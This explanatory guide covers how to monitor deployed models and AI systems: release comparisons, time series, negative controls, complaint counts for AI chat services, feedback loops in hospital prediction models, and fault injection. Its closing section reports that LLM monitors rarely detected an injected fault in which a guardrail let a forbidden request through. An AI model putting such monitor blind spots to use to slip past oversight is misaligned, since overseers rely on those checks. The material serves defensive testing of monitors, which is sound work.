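A new version can also affect customers who don't have it. Suppose the website's new version looks up each order several times and slows the database that the app also uses, so the app's assistant answers some questions without the order record. If this accounts for 0.3 points of the app's 0.7-point rise, the strike alone raised the app's error rate by only 0.4 points. The new version therefore raised the website's error rate by 1.1 points, not 0.8.

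Spillover affects randomised experiments and gradual releases in the same way. Google's chapter warns that a bad canary can harm the control group when the two share equipment. In an extreme case, a new version could overload the database and make both groups perform equally badly, so the comparison shows no difference.

The shop can check for spillover by comparing the control group's database retries and error rate with their values before the release. The strike could also raise them, but if the control group's retries increase as the new version gets more traffic, that would point to spillover. Giving each version its own database capacity prevents spillover. Assigning whole regions to each version does too, though customers in different regions may differ in other ways.

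### Interrupted time series

If everyone received the new version on the same day, the shop has no control group. It can instead use the earlier trend to predict what would have happened without the release. In a simple form described in *Natural Experiments*, an overview of methods for public health research, the analyst fits:

error rate = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since release

The variable "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in trend after it.

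Fitting a model that includes the existing trend is better than comparing averages from before and after a release. Suppose wrong answers were already increasing by 0.05 points a month, and the release changed nothing. The average for the 12 months after the release would still be 0.6 points higher than the average for the 12 months before it. In the fitted model, the existing trend would account for the whole rise.

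*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method on Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. They used 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events and included population size in the model, so that it compared rates instead of counts. Admissions after the ban were 11% lower than the model predicted without the ban, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 14%. Allowing for the seasons and for extra random variation in the counts widened the interval to about 5% to 16%.

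The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. In the Italian example, hospitals had been introducing a new diagnostic test since 2000, which can alter how many cases they record. The tutorial also warns about changes to data collection that coincide with the event under study. For the shop, new logging software installed with the new model would look like a sudden change in quality.

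Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand whether to expect a jump, a new slope or a delayed effect, because an analyst who chooses after seeing the data is more likely to mistake chance for an effect. If a release takes four days, the shop can leave those days out of the analysis. A slow release is harder to assess, because a long introduction leaves more room for other explanations. *Methodological Considerations for Use of Routine Health Information System Data*, a paper on malaria programmes, notes this problem and says that testing many possible starting dates has the same effect.

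A control series that the release couldn't have affected makes the design stronger. The shop could also stagger the release across countries, or withdraw it and see whether the error rate returns to the earlier trend. If the rate jumps in each country on that country's release date, a single outside event is an unlikely explanation.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a signal that the suspected confounder could affect but the suspected fault could not. Suppose weekly complaints about wrong answers rise from 200 to 340 after a new release, and a newspaper article about the shop appears in the same week. The article might have encouraged people to complain about everything. The shop checks complaints about damaged parcels, which the assistant can't cause, and finds that they rose from 500 to 700.

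Something other than the assistant has increased complaints. If it increased both kinds of complaint by the same proportion, it explains a 40% rise, or 80 of the 140 extra complaints about wrong answers. That leaves a further rise by a factor of about 1.2, with a 95% interval from just under 1 to 1.5 if each complaint is treated as independent. This is weak evidence of a problem with the release, so the shop should label a sample of conversations.

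*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a negative control. The suspected cause must not affect the control, and the control must share the sources of bias that affect the main result. Complaints about damaged parcels fail the first condition if the assistant handles damage claims and sends customers to the wrong form. They fail the second if the newspaper article was only about chatbots, because such an article would give customers no reason to complain about parcels.

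Even if complaints about parcels had stayed at 500, the shop could not have ruled out an effect of publicity. Bots and colleagues explain that a control may show no change because the sample is too small, because two biases cancel out, or because it doesn't share the relevant bias. A control that does change can also mislead. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that the change may come from measurement error or another bias that doesn't affect the main result.

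Researchers often don't examine the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of the papers explained why the control should share the bias of the main result. Before looking at the data, the shop should write down which confounder each control is meant to detect and how large a movement in the control would count as detecting it.

### Complaint counts for a growing service

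Public complaint counts are hard to interpret when the number of users is changing. Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million US reports over 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. The reports concerned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure.

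Ookla counted a day as a "high-signal disruption day" for a service when the service had more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period. The four AI apps together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

This measure can rise even when the system is no less reliable. Suppose that each day, one user in 1,000 reports a problem with a service. If the service has 10,000 users for the first 240 days and 110,000 for the remaining 231, daily reports rise from 10 to 110. The median for the whole period is 10, so the last 231 days all count as high-signal days, although users are no more likely to have a problem than before.

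Reports about Claude followed a similar pattern. They stayed close to zero until mid-July 2025, more than 190 of the 471 days, so the median for the whole period was probably no more than a few hundred. InfoCom's *Η Ookla καταγράφει αύξηση στις διακοπές λειτουργίας των εφαρμογών AI* (2026), a Greek report with more of the figures, gives a median of 2,830 reports a day for March 2026. If Claude's median for the whole period was below 283, at least half the days in March counted as high-signal days even if nothing unusual happened on them.

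User reports of problems with Claude rose about 6.5-fold, from 48,589 in the third quarter of 2025 to 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. The rate per user stayed the same if Claude's US users also increased 6.5-fold, but more than tripled if they only doubled. Ookla linked the pattern to growing use, model releases, limited capacity and usage limits, and did not attribute it to any single cause. The headline of IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), "AI platform reliability decreases as outages surge", is stronger than this data supports.

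A fall in problem reports is more informative when the number of users is growing. ChatGPT's median daily problem reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026. Unless its US user base shrank, reports per user also fell. The service may have become more reliable, as Advanced Television suggests, but users may also have stopped reporting familiar problems.

Raw report counts are best for detecting sudden events, because a service's user base changes little from one day to the next. Claude had 46,676 reports on 15 April 2026, more than 16 times its median day in March, and growth can't explain such a jump. But a spike doesn't show which part of the service failed. IEEE ComSoc notes that a failed prompt or a login problem can originate in the app, the provider's own systems, the cloud or the network. Copilot's reports cluster on working days, so an analyst who compares a weekend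 count with the median for the whole week could miss a fault.

Complaint counts are a poor way to compare services of different sizes. During simultaneous disruptions in September 2026, Notebookcheck reported a peak of more than 35,000 US reports for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude. Yet the companies' own figures showed that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%.

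An analyst can use availability as a second measure because it doesn't grow with the number of users. Anthropic reported availability of about 99.05% for Claude's API over the 90 days to late April 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) equates this to roughly 20 hours of disruption and calls it substandard for business services. So at least some of that spring's complaints probably reflected real faults. The figure doesn't show whether Claude had become less reliable than in 2025, and availability doesn't measure whether answers are correct.

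Rival services also make unreliable control groups. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* describes a rise in reports for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor within about half an hour on 3 September 2026. Cursor relies on other companies' models and blamed the problems at Claude and Grok. Google never confirmed a full outage of Gemini. None of the companies published a detailed explanation for the coincidence, but users locked out of one service may have moved to another and overloaded it. In that case, subtracting the rise in a rival's reports from the rise in ChatGPT's could remove part of the effect of ChatGPT's own outage.

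## When acting on predictions changes the outcomes being measured

Signals can be distorted by events outside the monitored system, such as a strike or a newspaper article, but also by people acting on the system's own predictions. If a hospital's model warns that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor prevents it, the records show a warning with no deterioration after it, which looks like a false alarm.

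### A model that looks worse because it works

Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients as likely to have an adverse event, and 60 of them would have one without treatment. Its positive predictive value is therefore 60%. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the events. Only 30 of the flagged patients now have an event, so the positive predictive value appears to be 30%.

The apparent sensitivity also falls. Another 40 events occur among the 900 unflagged patients, so the model identifies 60 of the 100 patients who would have an event. But the records contain only 70 events, 30 of them in flagged patients, so the measured sensitivity is 43% instead of 60%.

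Medical researchers call this the problem of confounding medical interventions. It can hide a real decline as well as create a false one:

| Situation | Flagged patients who would have an event without treatment | Events prevented | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the flags | 60 of 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Doctors act on the flags | 60 of 100 | 30 | 30% |
| The model gets worse, and doctors still act | 40 of 100 | 20 | 20% |
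| The model gets worse, and doctors ignore it | 40 of 100 | 0 | 40% |

If the model gets worse and doctors stop trusting it, its apparent positive predictive value rises from 30% to 40%. A monitor based on these records would show an improvement.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used the records of a published hospital model to simulate extra treatment for flagged patients. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with high scores have fewer events than patients with low scores, which happens when doctors prevent nearly all the events the model predicts.

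The shop would have the same problem if its staff corrected the answers in flagged conversations before customers could complain. Few flagged conversations would then lead to complaints, so the judge would seem to be flagging good conversations.

### Flags that create their own confirmation

Acting on a prediction can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 20% of patients have a mild infection that doctors find only by testing, and they normally test a quarter of patients. A model flags 100 of 1,000 patients at random, and doctors test all 100, plus the usual quarter of the other 900. They find 20 infections among the flagged patients (20%) and 45 among the others (5%). Flagged patients seem four times as likely to be infected, even though the true rate is 20% in both groups.

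Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, give the example of a model that predicts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient who comes to the emergency department if the model has rated them high-risk, and readmitting them makes the prediction come true.

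The shop avoids this because its reviewers don't see the judge's verdicts. A hospital can't easily do the same, because its labels come from the tests and treatments that doctors chose after seeing the prediction.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome, which is called the selective labels problem. For example, a bank finds out whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid theirs.

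Suppose the shop uses a model to screen 1,000 refund claims for fraud. The shop refuses the 100 most suspicious claims and pays the other 900, 18 of which it later finds were fraudulent. Its records don't show how many of the refused claims were fraudulent, so it can't calculate what share of the fraud the model caught. If 60 of the refused claims were fraudulent, the model caught 60 of 78 frauds, or 77%, but if only five were, it caught 5 of 23, or 22%.

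To find out, the shop could pay a random 20 of the 100 suspicious claims and investigate them afterwards. If 12 turn out to be fraudulent, it can estimate that about 60 of the 100 were, with a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 81. The model's sensitivity is then between 67% and 82%, and the shop has paid 12 fraudulent claims to learn this.

Doctors have long known a version of this problem called verification bias, in which a test result affects whether the patient gets a definitive examination. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease and a quick test detects 60 of them. Doctors biopsy everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, so they find about four of the 40 missed cases. The test appears to detect 60 of 64 cases, or 94%, when it actually detects 60%. The doctors could scale up the four cases to 40, as the shop scaled up its unflagged conversations, if they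 chose that tenth at random, but not if they chose the patients who seemed most ill.

### Scoring only predictions made before treatment

Evaluators can limit the effect of doctors' decisions by ignoring predictions made after doctors have started to act. This also tests whether a model is useful, because doctors learn nothing new from a warning about an illness they are already treating.

*Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning on electronic health record event sequences* (2019) describes an early way to check whether doctors already suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The method looks back up to 72 hours from each prediction for intravenous antibiotics or blood cultures, which suggest that they did.

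Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied the idea to a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cutoff and moved the cutoff earlier:

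| Predictions included | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Before those orders, the model did no better than guessing, and its positive predictive value was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis.

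Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that doctors were already worried. But part of the fall in its AUC is probably because less information is available early in a stay. To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that didn't use doctors' orders. When they moved the cutoff from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, the basic model's AUC fell less than that of Epic's model, from 0.60 to 0.51 compared with 0.62 to 0.47.

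The choice of cutoff matters because clinicians act well before the formal definition applies. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the usual definition. A model could therefore predict "sepsis" several hours ahead and still be too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the median alert from the first version of Epic's model came zero minutes before sepsis began.

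An Epic spokesperson responded by telling Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had used the model with other workflows and published findings on its positive effect on patients. Better outcomes would not show that the model recognises sepsis before doctors do, because an alert could also help patients by prompting staff to finish a treatment they have already begun.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. This is much better evidence of early warning than there was for the first version. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, most alerts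 were still false, with a positive predictive value of 13% to 26%.

These figures may be too favourable, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may have prompted some of those orders, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. A large distortion is less likely because the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version went live, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. But alerts could still change which patients get the label without changing how many do. The comparison between versions could also be slightly unfair, because both ran during the study but doctors saw only the new version's alerts.

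Moving the cutoff doesn't correct for events that treatment prevented. If an early warning leads to antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the study still counts the warning as a false alarm.

### Weighting untreated patients

Doctors tend to treat the patients at highest risk, so the untreated patients are healthier than average. Measuring the model on untreated patients alone would show how well it predicts what happens without treatment, but only for this healthier group.

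Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. For *n* flagged patients, the formula is:

positive predictive value = (1/*n*) × Σ (1 − *A*ᵢ) × *Y*ᵢ / *P*(*A*ᵢ = 0 | *x*ᵢ)

*A*ᵢ is 1 if patient *i* received treatment, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the patient had an adverse event. Both are 0 otherwise. *P*(*A*ᵢ = 0 | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that a patient with recorded characteristics *x*ᵢ goes untreated.

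Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients are at very high risk and the other 50 are at moderate risk. Without treatment, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second would have an event, which again totals 60 events. Doctors treat 40 patients in the first group and 10 in the second.

| | Untreated | Events among untreated | Chance of going untreated | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 10 of 50 | 8 | 0.2 | 8 / 0.2 = 40 |
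| Moderate risk | 40 of 50 | 16 | 0.8 | 16 / 0.8 = 20 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 24 | | 60 |

Without weights, 24 of the 50 untreated patients had an event, which gives a positive predictive value of 48%. Weighting gives the correct value, 60%.

The method assumes that the records contain everything that affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's risk, a condition called conditional exchangeability. If doctors also base treatment on signs of illness that nobody records, the untreated patients are healthier than their records suggest, and the estimate is too low.

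Weighting also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated. If doctors treated 49 of the 50 patients at very high risk, the one untreated patient would have a weight of 50. The estimate would be 70% if that patient had an event and 20% if not. Feng and colleagues note that positivity is more likely to fail when a model is more accurate.

### Monitoring over time when doctors respond

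A hospital that repeats this calculation every week also has to estimate how doctors make treatment decisions, and those decisions can change. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that avoids the weights and instead compares untreated patients with others who had the same predicted risk.

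If treatment depends only on the predicted risk, untreated patients with a prediction of 40% are typical of all patients with that prediction. Doctors may treat more of these patients as they come to trust the model, but about 40% of those still untreated should have an event. If that share rises to 50%, the model has become less accurate for those patients. The method tracks such deviations with a cumulative sum (CUSUM).

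The method can also work if doctors use information that isn't in the records, provided the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose that, among patients with a 40% prediction, the event rate is always five percentage points lower in untreated patients than in the whole group. If the rate among the untreated rises from 35% to 45%, the overall rate has also risen by ten points. But the bias could change if doctors begin to doubt the model and rely more on their own judgement. In the study's worst simulation, this happened at the same moment as the model's decline, and the power to detect the decline fell by 30%.

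Doctors' trust in the model can delay an alarm even when the assumptions hold. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Because few of those patients remained untreated, the monitor took much longer to detect model errors that grew mainly among them. Trust had little effect on detection time when risks also changed among low-risk patients.

The 2022 study also simulated monitoring a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using the past records of 2,434 patients. The simulated monitoring began in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020, with signs of a change from about May. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health, so the alarm didn't identify a cause. Doctors had never seen the model's predictions, so the example shows that the method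 can detect a change in real data, but not that it works when doctors respond to a model.

Feng and colleagues compared several monitoring strategies in their 2023 paper on hospital readmissions. In the simulations, doctors could offer a follow-up appointment to patients at high risk, and the model's accuracy changed after 500 patients. Six strategies each paired one of three definitions of good performance (average predictive values, predictive values within subgroups, or no overconfident predictions in any subgroup) with one of two kinds of data. The data came either from doctors choosing freely who got an appointment or from partly random assignment.

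A seventh, naive monitor did not account for the effect of the appointments. It detected the change fastest when every patient was affected, but only because the model's apparent positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors started using the model. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Of the six strategies that accounted for doctors' responses, checking for overconfident predictions was consistently the most powerful, though its result is harder to interpret than a familiar measure such as positive predictive value.

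Randomised data sped up detection when the change affected outcomes for patients given an appointment, because more patients received one than when doctors chose freely. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes for patients not given an appointment, because there were fewer of them.

### Adding back the events that treatment prevented

The methods above can detect a change, but Ansari and colleagues point out that the two monitoring methods from Feng's group do not estimate how accurate the model now is. Their own approach estimates how many events the model's alerts have prevented and adds them back:

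model's effect = (treatment effect × share treated) after deployment − (treatment effect × share treated) before deployment

corrected positive predictive value = observed positive predictive value − model's effect / share flagged

In the example with 1,000 patients, assume nobody received the treatment before deployment and doctors now treat the 10% whom the model flags. Treatment lowers their event rate from 60% to 30%, an effect of −0.3. Using the model therefore changes the event rate of the whole group by −0.3 × 0.1, or −0.03, which means 30 fewer events. The corrected positive predictive value is the observed 0.30 plus 0.03 / 0.10, or 60%.

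Sensitivity has a similar correction:

corrected sensitivity = 1 − share of all patients who are unflagged and have an event / (observed event rate − model's effect)

This gives 1 − 0.04 / (0.07 + 0.03), again 60%.

The 2026 study tested the formulas in four scenarios, using a million simulated patients, 100 simulated clinicians and 100 levels of response to the alerts. In the simplest scenario, the hospital introduced a new treatment together with the model. In the others, the model changed who received an existing treatment, and in the most complex one, a new test also prompted doctors to treat more patients. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in every scenario.

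The study is a preprint that tested the correction only in simulations. To apply it, a hospital would need a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which may be biased if doctors use unrecorded information. If the hospital in the example believed the effect was −0.4 instead of −0.3, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 70%. The error is smaller when the model adds few treatments. For example, if intensive care is always full, alerts change which patients get beds but not how many, so a constant error in the treatment effect largely cancels out.

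The formulas also assume that the model affects care only through its alerts. They would be wrong if doctors took the absence of an alert as reassurance and treated fewer unflagged patients. And they apply only to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or hospital visit, but many hospital models, including Epic's, update their predictions throughout a stay.

### Monitoring final outcomes

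A hospital could instead track the outcome it wants to improve, such as the total number of adverse events. In the example, events fall from 100 to 70 per 1,000 patients after the hospital introduces the model. Prevented events count as successes under this measure, so the hospital doesn't have to correct for them.

However, this measures the model, the doctors and the treatment together. If events rise from 70 back to 100, the model may have failed, doctors may have stopped reading its alerts, or the treatment may have run out. Ansari and colleagues add that outcomes can improve because of the season or other changes in care. The hospital would need a comparison group to separate these causes, as in the previous section, and a record of how often doctors see alerts and act on them.

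*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence their own outcomes, lists CB-PDD, a method designed to detect whether a model or something external caused a change in the data. It also notes that monitoring based on causal reasoning requires identifying the model's causal effect. Identifying that effect from observational data requires assumptions that nobody can fully check.

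### Withholding predictions from a random group

Randomisation avoids most of these assumptions. The model still scores every patient, but the hospital hides the scores of a few randomly chosen patients and records what happens to them. This is like randomly assigning customers to two versions of the shop's assistant, except that here one group's predictions are hidden.

Suppose the hospital flags 100 patients a month and hides ten of the flags. After a year, it has 120 hidden flags, and about 72 of those patients have had an event. The estimated positive predictive value is 60%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If treatment would have prevented half of those events, hiding the flags caused 36 of them. Hiding only two flags a month would reduce that number to about seven, but the margin of error would grow to about 20 points.

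Testing the model with its score hidden from doctors shows how well it predicts events under the care patients get without it. That care still includes treatment doctors start on their own. The result can be biased if doctors see the score elsewhere or have learned from earlier alerts which patients to watch.

The ethical objection is that some patients may be harmed so that the hospital can measure a model. Ansari and colleagues argue that the problem grows as doctors build the model into their work and using it becomes standard care, because patients without a prediction may then be at risk or get less than their fair share of attention. A hospital's reliance on a model can also make a comparison impractical. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the Epic model silently at the same time, but the hospitals were using them for care.

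The objection to withholding predictions is much stronger when the model has proven benefits. If Epic's first model did no better than guessing before treatment began, patients lost little when doctors couldn't see its early scores, and some avoided unnecessary antibiotics. But the 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues cites evidence that another sepsis system, TREWS, reduced deaths and organ failure, so hiding its alerts would be hard to justify.

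A second reply is that continuing without a reliable check also puts patients at risk, because the model could deteriorate unnoticed and give every later patient worse predictions. This risk justifies withholding some scores only if no safer method would detect the decline, and the hospital should still limit the harm. It could hide only scores close to the alert threshold, where the benefit of treatment is least certain, and stop as soon as patients whose scores are hidden do clearly worse. But hiding only these scores would reveal little about the model's accuracy for patients at the highest risk.

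Hospitals also have gentler options. They can run a new model silently before anyone depends on it, which gives an undistorted baseline but can't detect later decline. They can also use an encouragement design, which Feng and colleagues suggest for future research. For example, every doctor would see the score, and a randomly chosen group would also get a reminder to act on it. No one loses information, but a reminder changes fewer decisions than hiding the score would, so the hospital needs many more patients.

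Hiding some flags for measurement would do little harm to the shop's customers. Suppose staff normally correct flagged conversations while the customer is still there. If the shop hides a random tenth of the judge's 650 daily flags, about 16 customers a day get a wrong answer that staff would have corrected. Reviewers can read those conversations the next morning and write to the customers, so in most cases the only harm is a day's delay.

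## Testing monitors with deliberately introduced faults

Fault injection lets operators test a monitor without waiting for enough natural failures, which may take months. A tester introduces a fault of known kind and size, then records whether the alarm goes off and how soon. The tester also runs the monitor on matched cases without the fault to measure false alarms, because an alarm that always goes off would catch every fault.

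Suppose the shop raises an alarm when its judge flags unusually many conversations in a day. To test this alarm, the shop copies the records of 20 healthy days and replaces enough correct answers with wrong ones to raise the failure rate from 2% to 3%. The alarm goes off on 12 of the 20 altered days, so its sensitivity to this fault is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus ten points would take more than 90 days of records. The 60% applies to whole faults, not to single conversations like the 80% that the shop got from labelled samples.

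The alarm also goes off on one of the 20 unaltered days. If that day is among the 12, its alarm isn't evidence that the monitor detected the fault. Excluding that day, the monitor caught 11 of 19, or 58%.

### Checking that the fault took effect

A monitor can't catch a fault that never happened or left no evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, compared every faulty run of an agent with a fault-free run of the same task. When they delayed a message between two agents by 15 seconds, the step took anywhere from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in the fault-free run. Ordinary variation in the second agent's working time was so large that it often hid the delay.

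*Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) measures the share of injected faults that leave at least one expected sign in the system's logs. If that share is low, engineers need to record more before improving a monitor that reads those logs.

Evidence of a fault can also appear only after the agent has relied on false information. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) gave agents false information, for example by reporting a flight change as successful while leaving the reservation unchanged. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27.

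A tester who measures detection delay should record when the evidence appeared as well as when the fault began. Suppose an outdated refund policy goes live at midnight, the first refund question arrives at seven, and the alarm goes off at eight. The fault was live for eight hours, but the monitor detected it within an hour of the first evidence. The results should also include faults the monitor never catches, since averaging the delay over only the caught faults makes the monitor look too fast.

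### Kinds of fault

**Corrupted inputs.** *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) made data services return wrong numbers with the code that normally means success. Each fault repeated on every call, so an agent that tried again got the same wrong number. The shop could run the same kind of test with wrong delivery dates.

Good controls include unusual but healthy cases. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) tested whether an agent could tell faulty checking software from strange data. In some batches of 200 files, 20 rejected files were given the scores of accepted ones. Some of the 15 unmodified batches also resembled faulty ones, such as batches of structures that genuinely lack hydrogen. The shop's controls should likewise include days with a sale or a courier strike.

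**A weakened model.** *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without faults and 15 to 25 times with them, flipping two bits in one randomly chosen model weight before each faulty run. The TinyChange benchmark, described earlier, altered models in graded steps. The shop can't alter the weights of a rented model, but it can substitute a smaller model or delete part of the assistant's instructions.

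**Known-bad outputs.** Airport scanners sometimes show security staff an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag, to check that they are paying attention. The shop can do the same by hiding 20 conversations with planted errors among the 1,000 that reviewers read. If reviewers find 15 of them, they caught 75%. Reviewers should know that the shop does this, but not which conversations are fake. The shop has to remove the fakes before it calculates the failure rate. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) plants errors because natural ones are rare, unpredictable and costly to label, while a tester knows exactly which words of a planted error are wrong.

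To test a stress signal, the tester overloads the system by exhausting a resource such as processor time, memory or network capacity. The alarm is useful only if it comes while the system still meets its performance standard. Suppose a shop requires its AI system to reply within ten seconds, and tests it by sending more and more lookups to a copy of its order database. Retries set off the alarm at 700 lookups a minute, and replies start taking longer than ten seconds at 900. If the load on busy days rises by 50 lookups a minute every hour, the shop gets four hours' warning and needs only two to add capacity. A sudden jump from 600 to 1,000 would give it no warning, so the shop should test both patterns.

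In **incident replay**, the tester feeds the monitor recorded data from a past incident as if it were live, including the uneventful days before it. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) includes a real incident from a public code repository only if the code reproduces the symptom before the repair but not after it. The repaired version can serve as the matched control. Replay uses real faults, but only ones that somebody noticed. If engineers adjusted the monitor after the incident, catching that incident in replay is weak evidence that it would catch another.

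### Protecting users during tests

Netflix regularly and deliberately broke parts of its live service to check that the rest would keep working. Engineers call this chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. Wrong answers can harm customers, so operators should run most of these tests where customers won't be affected.

With copied traffic, the shop sends each message to both the live assistant and a faulty copy. The customer sees only the live reply, and the monitor reads only the copy's. The shop has to give the copy its own database and disconnect it from the payment system so that it can't issue real refunds. Running the copy roughly doubles the cost of running the model. Copied traffic also works poorly for long conversations, because the customer's next message responds to the live assistant and may not make sense after the copy's reply.

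Copied traffic can't test signals that depend on customers' reactions, such as complaints. For these, the shop can introduce a mild fault into a small release group. Adding three seconds to replies for 1% of customers would affect about 100 conversations a day and keep the typical reply well under ten seconds. The test should have a time limit and an automatic off switch. Giving even 1% of customers false refund deadlines would be wrong, and the shop can test that fault on recorded conversations instead.

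Testers should mark all test data so that it doesn't enter the next baseline, but they have to hide the marks from the monitor.

### Detection curves

A single sensitivity figure applies only to faults of one size. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of faults in cloud software, notes that a fault that stops a service from starting tests something different from a small defect that lets it keep running in an inconsistent state. The shop therefore repeats its test on the same 20 days with faults of several sizes:

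| Rise in failure rate | Alarms in 20 days | Detection probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 0% to 25% |
| 0.5 points | 4 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| 1 point | 12 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 2 points | 19 | 95% | 75% to 100% |
| 4 points | 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

A logistic curve combines these results and estimates the sizes in between:

detection probability = 1 / (1 + exp(2.8 − 3.1 × rise in points))

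According to this curve, the monitor has a 50% chance of catching a one-day rise of 0.9 points and a 90% chance of catching one of 1.6 points. The 95% interval for the 1.6-point estimate is about 1.3 to 2.3 points, assuming the runs are independent.

Testers should vary how long a fault lasts as well as how large it is, because a longer fault gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If the chances of detection were independent from day to day, a monitor with a 60% chance of catching a fault each day would catch it within three days 94% of the time.

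### Results for language-model agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran five multi-agent applications on five tasks each. They introduced ten kinds of fault and also ran every task without a fault, which gave 250 faulty runs and 25 fault-free ones. Five language models then read a record of each run, which contained no sign that faults had been introduced deliberately, and ranked the most likely faults.

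The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the correct fault first in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The table shows how many times out of 25 runs each model ranked the correct fault in its top three. The last row instead counts the fault-free runs that the model classified as fault-free.

| Introduced fault | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
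| A tool returns an error | 24 | 23 to 25 |
| A message between agents times out | 23 | 6 to 23 |
| A tool takes 15 seconds longer | 11 | 0 to 11 |
| An agent repeats the same tool call | 2 | 2 to 12 |
| A tool's output is corrupted | 4 | 0 to 5 |
| A guardrail lets a forbidden request through | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| No fault | 22 | 1 to 24 |

Naming the fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so 24.8% understates how well these models would do as simple alarms. The guardrail result is more worrying, because the models usually judged those runs to be fault-free. A guardrail is a check that blocks forbidden requests, and a forged "pass" looks just like a real one to a monitor that doesn't know the rule. Giving the models the fault-free run for comparison did not help with this fault, though it raised one model's recognition of excessively long inputs by 55 percentage points.

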